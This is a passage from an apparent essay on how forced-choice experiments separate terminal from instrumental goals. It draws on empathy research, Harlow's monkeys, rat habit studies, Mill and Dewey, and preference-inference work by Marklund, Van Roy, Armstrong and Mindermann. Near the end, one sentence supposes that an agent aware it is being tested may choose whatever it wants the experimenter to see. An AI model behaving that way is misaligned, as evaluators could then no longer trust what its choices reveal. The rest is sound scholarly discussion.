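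A high-empathy observer who doesn't care about Elaine's welfare could then be like the diner who eats vegetables both for her health and for her mother's approval. If ending her own distress and avoiding guilt each matter more to her than avoiding the shocks, she will help when she has only an easy escape or only a good excuse. Her indifference to Elaine's welfare would show only if she had both at once.

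Batson claimed in his 2011 book *Altruism in Humans* that no known egoistic explanation "or any combination of them" could account for the evidence. May mentions Cialdini's objection but doesn't try to answer it. He assumes, as Batson does, that the experiments are similar enough for one explanation to cover them all. He also notes that Stich, Doris and Roedder, who wrote a long critique of Batson's work, discuss doubts about how strong Cialdini's objection is.

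There are two reasons to think this objection is weaker than it looks. First, some experiments removed more than one motive. A student who secretly turned Janet down would have escaped both blame and any further contact with her. Second, the egoist also has to explain the low-empathy participants, who stopped helping when the experimenters removed a single motive. To do so, the egoist must say that empathy adds several selfish motives, each strong enough to produce helping when another is gone. That is possible, but much more complicated than the view that empathy makes people care about the victim.

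The direct way to settle the question would be to remove all these motives at once, by giving participants an easy escape, an assurance that they would soon forget the experience, complete secrecy, a good excuse not to help and something cheerful to look forward to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a selfish motive that even this would not rule out. Many people believe in a God who sees everything, including what they do with sealed envelopes. If they also believe that he is more likely to punish them for refusing someone who arouses their empathy, they may help Janet in secret for fear of punishment. An experimenter could test whether the same pattern appears among people who don't believe in any such being.

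### Replications and the current state of the debate

Most of these experiments are decades old and had few participants, and many results from small psychology studies have since failed when repeated. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues registered a plan in advance and ran a much larger study online, with 680 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the outcome reassuring because it clearly supported the link between empathy and helping.

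Egoists and altruists agree that empathy makes people more helpful, but they disagree about the motive. The crucial finding about the motive is that high-empathy people keep helping even when they could reach their selfish goals more easily in another way. A large repeat of the experiment with Elaine, with hundreds of people in each group instead of 11, would be more useful to the debate than further evidence that empathy makes people helpful.

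On balance, the experiments make it hard to defend simple forms of egoism, such as the view that people help only to stop watching someone suffer, or only to look good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless considers Batson's case for altruism inconclusive, partly because egoism and altruism could both be false. People may help because they want to uphold a principle such as fairness, or to follow some other norm they learned from their culture, rather than to promote anyone's welfare, including their own. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence for or against principles as ultimate goals.

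Forced choices could also separate these goals from altruism by making participants choose between following the norm and helping the victim. For example, an experimenter might offer to help the victim only if the participant breaks a rule of fairness. A participant who refuses shows that fairness matters more to her in that case, while one who agrees shows that it isn't her only reason for helping.

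Experiments with very young children may avoid some of these complications, but they control for far fewer selfish motives than Batson's do. Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room, unasked and unrewarded, to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Children of that age probably aren't managing their reputations, but their parents may have praised them many times for helping. The children may have started to help for the praise and now help without expecting any.

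## Habits, and means that have become ends

A child who first helped for praise and now helps without it may have come to want to help for its own sake. Or she may be after some other benefit that nobody has thought of, as agent D was when she ate vegetables for her mother's approval. Or she may just have got into the habit of picking things up. In all three cases she keeps helping after the praise has stopped, but helping has become an end only in the first.

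### Infant monkeys and milk

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that an infant's love for its mother starts as a means to food. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) describes their theory that the infant learns to want its mother because she is there whenever its hunger, thirst or pain is relieved. Harlow doubted this because things that animals learn to want by association with food soon lose their appeal when the food stops, but people go on loving their mothers for life.

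Harlow gave eight newborn macaque monkeys two artificial mothers each. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. He heated both, but four of the infants could get milk only from the cloth mother, and the other four only from the wire mother. The infants could move about freely, and a device recorded how long they spent on each mother.

For the four infants that fed from the wire mother, this was close to a separation test, because milk and softness came from different mothers. As these infants got older, they responded less to the wire mother and more to the cloth mother. If infants want a mother for her milk, the four should have grown more attached to the wire mother as they learned where the milk was. When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

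Harlow also reports how many hours a day another four monkeys, raised without an artificial mother, spent on each kind. He put a cloth mother and a wire mother in their cages when the monkeys were 250 days old and eating solid food, so neither mother gave milk. At first the monkeys screamed and kept away. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. Monkeys raised with both mothers from birth spent about twice as long on the cloth mother as these four did.

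Harlow's results show that the infants' attachment didn't depend on milk, so the cloth mother was terminal relative to milk. But the hours they spent with each mother don't show that monkeys want comfort more than food, because an infant could drink from the wire mother and go straight back to the cloth one, and drinking takes less time than cuddling. To rank the two, Harlow would have had to make each infant choose one mother for the whole day, and a hungry infant might well have picked the wire one.

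The cloth mother may still have been a means to something else, such as feeling safe. In a strange room, the infants showed about half as much distress when she was there. Harlow later put her under a clear plastic box. The monkeys were frustrated at first, but soon began to explore the room and bring objects back to the box. They were almost as calm as when they could touch her. By that age, at least, they got some of their security from her without any contact.

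Harlow also suspected that the infants were attracted by more than softness. They responded differently to the cloth mother and to a cloth-covered slope, which suggested that having something to cling to mattered too. He was also starting to compare rocking mothers with still ones. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) calls the time spent cuddling a "strong but perhaps not conclusive" index of attachment.

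### Rats and spoiled food

Harlow's wire-fed infants never got milk from the cloth mother, so they couldn't have learned to want her for it. Researchers who study habits let an animal work for food first and then spoil the food, a method called outcome devaluation. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, described experiments with three stages:

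1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also got a second kind, which came whether or not they pressed.
2. With no lever present, the experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the first food, and others ill after they ate the second. The rats developed an aversion to whichever food had preceded their illness.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

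The experimenters withheld the food in the last stage because a rat that got it would learn directly that pressing now brought something repulsive. Without it, the rat had to combine two things it already knew, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now repulsive. The second food controlled for the possibility that illness makes rats press less in general.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, so they had been pressing at least partly to get that food. Agent B switched in the same way when vegetables stopped making her healthy.

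In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on the length of training. Rats with moderate training pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats with much longer training kept pressing as before. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) reports that many later studies replicated this.

Psychologists usually conclude that the long-trained rats press out of habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the response regardless of what the food is now worth to them. Yet these rats seem to pass the dead-end test, since they choose to press even though the only known benefit has gone.

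One reason is that habit explains the result without assuming that the rat has acquired a new want. Keramati and colleagues compare two ways of choosing. A rat that plans looks ahead to the food, so pressing is no longer worthwhile if the food's reward has changed from 1 to −1. A rat acting from habit relies on a value for pressing that it stored while the food was good. It fell ill away from the lever, so it has had no chance to correct that value. In decision-tree terms, the habit rests on an out-of-date *total value*, and the reward for pressing itself may have been zero all along.

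Another reason is the kind of training that produces the effect. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the effect depends on whether the animal still experiences a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. After long training, a rat presses at a steady rate and food arrives at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. The rat forms a habit sooner if an experimenter makes the link weak from the start, for example by making food available only after unpredictable waits, so that pressing faster earns hardly any more. A liking for pressing that came from its association with food ought to develop whether or not pressing faster earned more.

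Klossek, Yu and Dickinson found a similar effect in children aged three and four. The children could perform two actions, each of which played a different video clip. During training, some could choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time. Both groups had the same amount of practice with each action. The experimenters then showed the children one of the clips until they were tired of it. Children who had been able to choose preferred the action that played the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally often.

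Long training doesn't always produce this insensitivity. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just had free access to it. The schedule delivered alcohol roughly in proportion to the number of presses, so we would expect this from Dickinson's account.

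Insensitivity can also develop quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when a lever slid into the cage. The rats responded to devaluation after one session but had become insensitive by the sixth. The lever's sudden appearance may have become a strong cue to press it. To interpret an animal's persistence, we therefore need to know how it was trained as well as for how long.

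### Telling a habit from a new end

All this makes habit the more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that some rats have come to want to press. The same uncertainty applies to a language model that collects a useless key.

A better test is whether the agent will do something *new* to get the thing. Habits tie a particular action to a particular situation. If an agent wants something, it can also learn other ways to get it.

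An experimenter could take the lever away from a long-trained rat and offer it two chains, one of which it must pull for the trial to continue. One chain brings back the lever, which no longer gives food. The other brings an unfamiliar metal bar that the rat can push. If the rat has only a habit, it should press the lever whenever the lever appears, but it has no reason to prefer the chain that brings it. If the rat wants to press the lever, it should learn to pull that chain.

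The lever might still attract the rat because it used to be paired with food. But Harlow notes that such attractions fade fairly quickly when the food stops, so the experimenter should repeat the test for many days. A lasting preference would be good evidence that pressing had become an end relative to food.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) describes a simpler test, in which rats could press either the lever they had trained on or an unfamiliar one. A rat that enjoys pressing might well try both, but so might a rat whose habit has spread to anything that looks like a lever. This test therefore can't replace one that requires a new action.

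Harlow's monkeys passed a test much closer to the one with the chains. After taking away their artificial mothers, he either put the cloth mother in a compartment locked with three fastenings or left the compartment empty. Before each test he let the monkey in through an unlocked door so that it knew whether the cloth mother was there. Monkeys that had found the cloth mother inside worked at the fastenings much more than monkeys that had found the compartment empty, and a habit of clinging to cloth wouldn't make a monkey do that.

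### Money and the sea

People seem to acquire new ends in this way too. The best-known example is money, from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill says money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it with the things it buys, and many come to want it for itself. Their desire to have money can be stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought power, fame and virtue could become ends in the same way.

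Mill also believed that people ultimately desire only happiness. To reconcile the two claims, he said that when someone wants money for itself, money has become part of his happiness. G. E. Moore ridiculed this in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither. Moore concluded that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which his own theory relied.

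If Mill meant that *having* money gives the miser pleasure, money might still be a means to that pleasure. We could ask the miser to choose between keeping his fortune but believing for the rest of his life that he had lost it, and losing it but believing that he still had it. If he wants only the pleasure of thinking himself rich, he should choose to lose the money, so choosing to keep it would show that he wants something else as well.

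Mill held that desiring a thing is the same as finding the idea of it pleasant. He could therefore reply that the miser who keeps his fortune finds the idea of keeping it more pleasant at the moment of choosing. But Mill could say the same of whichever option the miser chose, so no choice could count against this reply.

Habit can look like desire because, as Mill wrote, "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". A rich man who still turns off every light may care about the money, or he may do it out of habit after fifty years.

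The psychologist Gordon Allport based a theory of personality on this change from means to ends. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. The link between this longing and his old need for money is "historical, not functional".

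Habit can explain much of Allport's other evidence just as well. Some rats kept taking a long path for a while after they had learned a shorter one. After an experimenter put an irritant on their ears, other rats developed a habit of cleaning them and were still doing it a month later, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up their pace when the bonus stopped.

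The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to theories of this kind. If practice turns means into motives, he argued, the skills we practise most should be our strongest motives, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted that a perfected skill usually doesn't motivate people. He thought a skill drives people only while they are still trying to master it, and that a craft or a science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody ever perfects it.

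His banker is a better example of a new end than his rats, because nothing in a bank would trigger a sailor's habits. If the banker takes unpaid leave, buys a boat and learns to use modern navigation equipment, he is finding new means to get to sea. He may still want the sea for what it leads to, such as escape from the bank or the company of old friends. An experimenter could test this by offering him a voyage without his friends, or the same amount of leave on land.

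### Ends at different times

A test shows what an agent values when it chooses, and reveals nothing directly about what it valued before. Suppose we offer a man this forced option:

- a chest of coins → he keeps it for life but can never spend, lend or bequeath them
- a good dinner → no further consequences

The table gives invented values for the man at 20 and at 60.

| | At 20 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
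| Reward for having the coins | 0 | 6 |
| Value of what the coins would buy | 10 | 1 |
| Reward for the dinner | 2 | 2 |
| Choice if he can spend the coins | coins, 10 to 2 | coins, 7 to 2 |
| Choice if he can never spend them | dinner, 2 to 0 | coins, 6 to 2 |

At both 20 and 60, he prefers coins he can spend to the dinner. The dead-end test shows that he wanted the coins only as a means at 20 but wants them for themselves at 60. His choice at 60 doesn't show whether he always wanted coins for themselves, and proof that he first saved money to feed his family wouldn't show that he still wants it for that reason.

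If we repeat the test every year to find out when the change happened, the year in which his choice switches will depend on what else we offer. If his reward for the coins rises steadily from 0 to 6 over the 40 years, it passes 2 when he is about 33, and he then starts to prefer the coins to the dinner. If we offered a snack worth 1 instead, he would switch at about 27, though he had begun to value the coins for themselves before either age.

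### Ends that become means again

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that people have any permanent ends. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he criticised the idea that we ought to aim at a fixed end beyond all our activities. He thought of an end as a provisional aim that we revise when we see what comes of pursuing it. Once we reach it, it becomes a means to whatever we do next.

The same thing can therefore be an end at one time and a means at another. Dewey argues in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, just as they should enjoy poetry. If they never do, he says, arithmetic will be less useful to them as a tool.

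Forced choices can reveal a person's ends even if those ends later change. An eight-year-old girl might choose sums over drawing when neither will earn her praise or be useful later. At 30, as an accountant, she might choose drawing. The two results are consistent because each shows only what she wanted at the time.

Dewey also thought we should judge a thing together with its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who likes ice cream but discovers it gives her a stomach ache because she can't digest lactose. She considers her options and decides to eat lactose-free ice cream instead. On Dewey's view, ordinary ice cream seemed good to her but wasn't really good, given what it led to.

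If an experimenter gave her a pill that prevented the ache, her choice between the two kinds would show which she preferred for its taste. It wouldn't settle what she should buy when she has no pill, which is the kind of question Dewey wanted value judgements to answer. She may also have lost her taste for ordinary ice cream since learning what it does to her. In that case the test would correctly show her present taste, but not her earlier one.

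### Values that grow out of strategies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned the distinction with an analogy from evolution. Plants depend so heavily on their genes for chlorophyll that these genes rarely change, and later genes evolved to work with them. Calling the chlorophyll genes "terminal" would lead to the correct prediction that other genes would evolve in ways that help pass them on. But other genes could still replace them if the change didn't disrupt everything built around them.

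Ngo suggests that human values develop in a similar way. Children begin with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become values themselves, and the children then find strategies for achieving those. He would describe a person's goals by how much power each has over the others and how easily it could be replaced, rather than dividing them into terminal and instrumental goals.

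A forced choice can test how replaceable a goal is. Suppose a woman took up running to lose weight, and now her friends, holidays and daily routine all revolve around it. She refuses to give it up. This may be because so much else depends on it, or because she wants to run. We can offer her a choice between running and cycling, with the same friends, holidays and effect on her weight either way. If she is happy to switch, running was a means that had become hard to replace. If she insists on running, it is terminal relative to those benefits.

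Ngo is probably right that many goals lie between terminal and instrumental, and that people often acquire new ends by pursuing old ones. But many people work for decades in jobs they never come to love, and others love something the first time they try it, without having wanted it as a means to anything. The distinction also helps predict how people will respond to new information, because instrumental values change with beliefs about consequences and terminal values needn't.

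### Goals in a loop

If we draw an arrow from each goal to the goal it serves, a terminal goal is one with no arrow leading out of it. A set of goals could in principle have no terminal goal. In the simplest case, an agent wants A only to get B, and B only to get A.

The formula for total value shows what is odd about this agent. A and B both have a reward of 0, so with a discount factor of γ,

total value of A = γ × total value of B

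total value of B = γ × total value of A

Together these make the total value of A equal to γ² times itself. If γ is less than 1, the total value must be 0, so the agent has no reason to go round the loop rather than do nothing.

An agent that acts on stored values, as the long-trained rats seem to, could still keep going for a while. Suppose it has come to value both A and B at 5 and repeatedly updates each value from the other. If γ is 0.9, the values fall to 4.5, then 4.05, and approach 0. If γ is 1, they stay at 5 forever. The two values are consistent, so the agent never detects an error, even though neither state gives any reward.

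We can test whether an agent is like this by breaking the loop. We offer it a choice between A, with no B to follow, and a biscuit it likes a little. Then we offer it a choice between B, with no A to follow, and the same kind of biscuit. If the agent knows the loop is broken and values neither A nor B for any other reason, it will choose the biscuit both times.

When people pursue two things, each as a means to the other, they tend to have a further end that is easy to miss. Someone playing a video game may kill monsters to gain experience points, and want the points so that she can kill more monsters. Suppose she turns down monsters that give no points, and turns down points when there are no monsters left to fight, but would rather play the whole game than sit quietly, even if nobody will ever know how she did. Then she must get something from the combination that she doesn't get from either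 part. She may enjoy getting better at something. If so, she should be just as happy with a different game in which she improves as fast.

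## What the agent believes and how well it chooses

An agent that hasn't noticed that a loop is broken will keep choosing A and B over the biscuit. Its choice depends on the decision tree it believes it faces, which may differ from the one the experimenter built. For the same reason, agent B kept eating vegetables when she doubted the cook's pill, and Batson's results are hard to interpret if participants doubted that leaving would end their distress. An experimenter who can't correct an agent's beliefs needs a way to infer what it wants from choices based on mistaken beliefs.

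### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy propose a way to do this, using their example of a robot on a grid with a treasure. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the treasure, and starts five steps from it. A person compares two short paths. On the leftward path, the robot takes one step away from the treasure and stops at the edge of the grid. On the rightward path, it takes two steps towards the treasure.

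Someone who knows the edges are solid will expect the robot to need six more steps after the leftward path. Someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will expect only two. Both will expect three more steps after the rightward path.

| | Leftward path | Rightward path |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along the path | −1 | −2 |
| What follows, if the edges are solid | 4 | 7 |
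| Total, if the edges are solid | 3 | 5 |
| What follows, if the grid wraps round | 8 | 7 |
| Total, if the grid wraps round | 7 | 5 |

The two people want the same thing but choose different paths, so they can't be choosing only by the rewards along each path.

Knox and colleagues proposed another model, in which people score each step by how far it falls short of the best step available. A program that uses this model with the correct layout, in which the edges are solid, will misinterpret the person who thinks the grid wraps round. The model assumes that she knows the layout, so the program infers that she wants something at the left edge.

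Marklund and Van Roy's program instead learns two separate numbers for each state, a reward and an estimate of what will follow:

score of a path = rewards along the path + estimate of what follows its last state

The estimate represents whatever the person believes, right or wrong. The program can separate the reward from the estimate because a path collects the reward of every state it passes through, while the estimate counts only where the path stops. The person's mistake about the edges raises the score of a path that stops at the left edge, but not the score of one that touches the left edge and stops elsewhere. If she really wanted the robot to be at the left edge, both paths would score higher.

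The comparisons should include paths that start in different places. Otherwise, if rewards can depend on the action and actions have deterministic results, potential shaping can move value between the rewards and the estimates without changing any of the agent's choices.

### Two axioms and a theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works if a person satisfies two axioms:

- Some assignment of rewards captures her preferences among endless futures, including gambles between them. She prefers whichever future has the higher expected total in the long run.
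- She has some picture of how events will continue after any path. She prefers one path to another exactly when she prefers the endless future that begins with that path and continues according to her picture.

They prove that some combination of rewards and estimates reproduces all her preferences between short paths, and that in *any* such combination the rewards rank endless futures the way she does. A program can therefore look for a combination that fits her choices, throw away the estimates and keep the rewards.

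Her beliefs about the future don't need to be accurate, because they affect only the estimates, which the program throws away, and the average reward per step that she expects. The proof subtracts this average, a constant, from every reward, which doesn't change how the rewards rank endless futures.

Marklund and Van Roy tried the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could walk through a wall and come out the opposite side, so she overvalued the other corners. The program recovered the same rewards from both. With pairs of short paths that stopped on different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal had a reward of 1 and every other square 0. It learned faster when both paths stopped on the same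 square, as in the equal-consequence test.

These simulated people followed the scoring rule exactly, apart from logistic slips. If real people score steps in the way Knox and colleagues suggest, and have false beliefs, Marklund and Van Roy's program will also learn that they want to go left. The theorem has other conditions too:

- The person's rewards must depend on states that the program can observe. If agent D compared clips of lunches that didn't show her mother, the program would have no state to which it could attach her mother's approval.
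- Her picture of the future must stay fixed. A real person who saw the robot bump into a wall might stop believing that it could walk through.
- In her picture, the starting point can't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. This excludes someone who thinks that one wrong turn traps the robot for ever, although adding fictitious states to the model can repair some violations of the second axiom.

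### Opposite goals, same behaviour

An observer has to assume something about how well a person chooses, as well as what she believes. The methods so far assume either that she takes the best option or that she makes random errors as the logistic rule predicts. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without any such assumption.

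One of their examples is a poker player who must either call, matching her opponent Bob's bet so that the better hand wins, or fold and let him have the money. Her hand is very strong and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That's unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, but calling is the best choice in both, given what she believes.

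An experimenter could separate these two by showing her Bob's cards. If she can see that she is ahead, she will call if she wants money and fold if she is acting out of love. But this test assumes that she does what she thinks will get her what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide an agent into its rewards and a *planner*, the procedure that turns those rewards into choices, and the observer sees only the choices.

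Suppose agent E's rewards are all the opposite of agent B's. She likes vegetables, dislikes ice cream and hates being healthy. She also always chooses the option with the *lower* total value. The table gives the total value of the chosen meal first.

| | Agent B (takes the better option) | Agent E (takes the worse option) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for vegetables, ice cream and health | −1, 2, 5 | 1, −2, −5 |
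| Ordinary lunch | vegetables, 4 to 2 | vegetables, −4 to −2 |
| Equal-consequence test | ice cream, 7 to 4 | ice cream, −7 to −4 |
| Dead-end test | ice cream, 2 to −1 | ice cream, −2 to 1 |
| Separation test | crackers and pill, 5 to −1 | crackers and pill, −5 to 1 |

Agent E always makes the same choices as agent B. Her rewards are the reverse of agent B's, which swaps better and worse in every comparison, but her perverse planner swaps them back. The cook could tell agents A and B apart by changing what followed each meal, but no change to the environment will tell agent B from agent E. Asking them won't help either, because their answers also come from their planners.

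Any rewards fit any behaviour, because a planner might ignore the rewards and do what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever someone does to help the agent, some rewards that fit its behaviour would make the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that agent E, though she sounds far-fetched, is about as simple an explanation as agent B, so we can't reject her for being more complex. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. We can turn a program for agent B into one for agent E by adding an instruction that reverses all the rewards and another that makes the planner reverse them back before it chooses. These instructions add only a few lines, however complicated the person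 is.

The simplest explanations of an agent's behaviour are useless. One is that she wants nothing and just does what she does. Another is that she earns a point for each thing she does, and chooses perfectly. Each takes only a line or two more than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than these, because a program that contains her rewards and her planner can produce her behaviour with one more short instruction.

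The true explanation of a human being is probably longer, because it has to include her biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that people will pay different amounts for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a person would specify how much this affects her and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

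This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Their proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language that expresses any chosen explanation in one character. But the problem with agent E doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if true explanations were short, their opposites would be nearly as short.

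They consider some repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Limiting the complexity of the rewards alone or of the planner alone doesn't help either, because each useless explanation makes one of the two trivial. Requiring the rewards and the planner to be about equally complex fails too, because an explanation could use one useless explanation in half of all situations and the other in the rest. This requirement also wouldn't exclude agent E, whose rewards and planner are almost exactly as complex as agent B's.

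### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what somebody wants and when she is being foolish. But this agreement has limits. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

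*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the pair, compares explanations of behaviour with theories in physics. If a rival to general relativity makes exactly the same predictions, no data will ever favour one over the other, but this has no practical importance because either theory will do for predicting. Rival explanations of a person's behaviour also make the same predictions, but which one is true matters, at least to someone who wants to help her. The explanations that fit agents B and E predict the same lunches but have opposite implications for whether to protect the diner's health.

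Looking inside the agent might help. If the poker player were a computer program, we could see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards and called when they were above one half, or estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were below one half. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would have to know what each part of the program represented, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled.

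Forced-choice tests rely on the mild assumption that an agent usually takes the option it prefers when it has two simple options and knows what will follow each. Hardly anyone would doubt this of a diner choosing between two dishes. But the experimenter has to assume it before the test, and no result of the test can confirm it.

The assumption is much less safe when the reward comes later. Suppose two students spend the evening on their phones instead of revising. One cares little about the exam, while the other cares a lot but gives only a fifth of the proper weight to anything that isn't immediate.

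| | Student who cares little | Impatient student |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an evening on the phone | 3 | 3 |
| Reward for passing the exam | 2 | 10 |
| Choice on the night | phone, 3 to 2 | phone, 3 to 2 |
| Choice a week ahead | phone, 3 to 2 | revision, 2 to 0.6 |

A week ahead, neither the phone nor the exam is immediate, so the impatient student discounts both to a fifth of their value and now prefers to revise. If we offer to lock up the students' phones on the night, only she will accept. In 2015, Evans and colleagues wrote programs that use differences like this to infer people's preferences and biases together. This works because the researcher tells the programs which kinds of bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann mention as promising a less restrictive attempt, in which a program starts with the logistic rule and then adapts to fit an agent's systematic mistakes.

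### Do people follow their plans?

The test of the two students compares a plan with a choice on the night. When we work backwards through a decision tree, we assume that the agent will choose as it planned and that at each point it looks only at what lies ahead. Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, tested both assumptions in five experiments with 208 students at two American universities.

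In the first four experiments, the tree ended in a choice between a sure 50 cents and a gamble. The gamble gave the student an even chance of winning $1.20 or of having to do between 10 and 50 addition problems. To reach this choice, she had to get past four chance events, and she had about an even chance of getting past all four. Before each event, she could pay a cent to go on or take 4 cents and stop.

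Each student met the last choice in three forms:

- as a *planned* choice, which she made at the start and the computer carried out if she got to the end;
- as a *final* choice, which she made when she got there;
- as an *isolated* choice, with the rest of the tree removed.

The fifth experiment used sure amounts of $7 to $11 and a gamble on getting more or less than that. It paid everyone at the end of the session, so a planned choice involved no longer a wait than a final one. This is how often students took the gamble:

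| | Planned | Final | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue University, arithmetic as the penalty | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana University, arithmetic as the penalty | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana University, money only | 61% | 50% | 44% |

In all three groups, the planned choices differed significantly from the final and isolated choices combined. Purdue students gambled a little more often than they had planned, and Indiana students gambled less. The final and isolated choices did not differ significantly from each other. In an earlier experiment by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), each person made only one choice, and the pattern was similar.

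Busemeyer and colleagues explain this by saying that a gamble's attractions and drawbacks both gain influence as the moment of choice approaches. For many people the drawbacks gain influence faster, so they lose their nerve. Others suggest that people are bad at predicting how they will feel. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth experiment removed the difference in waiting time.

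The final and isolated choices were very similar, which is good news for forced-choice tests. It suggests that an experimenter can cut off the earlier part of a tree and still see the choice people would have made after going through it. However, the final choice favoured the gamble slightly more in all three groups, perhaps because students who liked the gamble were more willing to keep paying to reach it, so more of them reached the final choice.

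The planned choices give us reason to be careful about asking people in advance what they would choose. A diner who tells the cook on Monday that she would take nutrient-free vegetables on Friday may not take them when she sees the plate. We also can't tell from the mismatch which answer reflects what she wants. The Indiana students may have wanted to gamble and lost their nerve, or they may not have wanted to and had forgotten how much they dislike arithmetic. In the example of the two students, we made a normative assumption by treating the plan as sensible and the evening on the phone as a mistake.

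Busemeyer and colleagues also gave students exactly the same choice twice. When many other choices came in between, the students changed their answers roughly 30% of the time. They changed their answers about 8 percentage points more often than that between a planned and a final choice, and only about 1 point more often between a final and an isolated choice.

One switch proves little, because a diner sometimes picks the meal she likes less. If these slips are independent, a diner who changes her answer 30% of the time when offered the same choice again picks her preferred meal about 82% of the time. She would therefore pick the other meal nearly one time in five even if removing the nutrients made no difference to her. Slips should be rarer when one meal is much better than the other, but the cook would still learn more by serving each pair several times.

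### Goals that serve many ends

Even if an agent has true beliefs and never makes a mistake in choosing, its choices may reveal little about its ends. Suppose we watch a farmer plough a field, sow it, weed it, spray for pests and fence it. Each job makes us surer that he wants a crop, but we don't learn whether he means to eat it or sell it, because he would do the same jobs either way.

The same is true of any goal that serves many ends. Agent B gives up ice cream for her health. We have assumed that health is an end for her, but she may want it only so that she can keep playing tennis. None of the cook's three tests would show this, because they change her health but not what she can do with it.

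If an agent pursues a goal that it expects to harm some end, that is evidence that it doesn't care most about that end. For example, if the farmer grows a crop even though he expects a government he loathes to seize it, that is evidence that he doesn't care most about denying the government food.

The form of resource a person wants can also reveal what they want it for, but only if that form is hard to exchange for another. A medieval farmer who wanted an ox probably wanted it for work such as ploughing or hauling, because he couldn't heat his house with it. Someone who wants electricity today could use it for heating, transport or almost anything else. Money is even easier to exchange, so wanting more of it fits nearly every end a person could have. A traveller who swaps a few hundred dollars for local currency reveals a little more, because she has gone to some trouble to get money that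 is most useful for small purchases nearby.

An experimenter can therefore learn more by making resources hard to exchange. He could offer a saver a choice between a voucher for her children's school fees and an equally valuable voucher for a boat, and forbid her to sell either. He could offer the farmer seed for a crop that his family can eat but nobody will buy, or seed for an inedible crop that sells well. If the farmer takes the crop he can eat, food matters more to him than the other things he could do with the money. If he takes the crop he can sell, he may still plan to spend the money on food, so the experimenter would have to prevent that too. An agent that knows someone is testing it may also choose whatever it wants the experimenter to see, because the experimenter's good opinion may be useful for many ends.

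## Values that depend on context, and outcomes described anew

The cook's tests change what follows a meal and depend on the meal itself keeping its value. But people want some things for their own sake only in the right setting, so an experimenter who changes the setting may destroy what they wanted. It is also hard to say what a person chose, because observers can describe the same choice in more or less detail and so attribute different ends to the person.

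### Wholes and their parts

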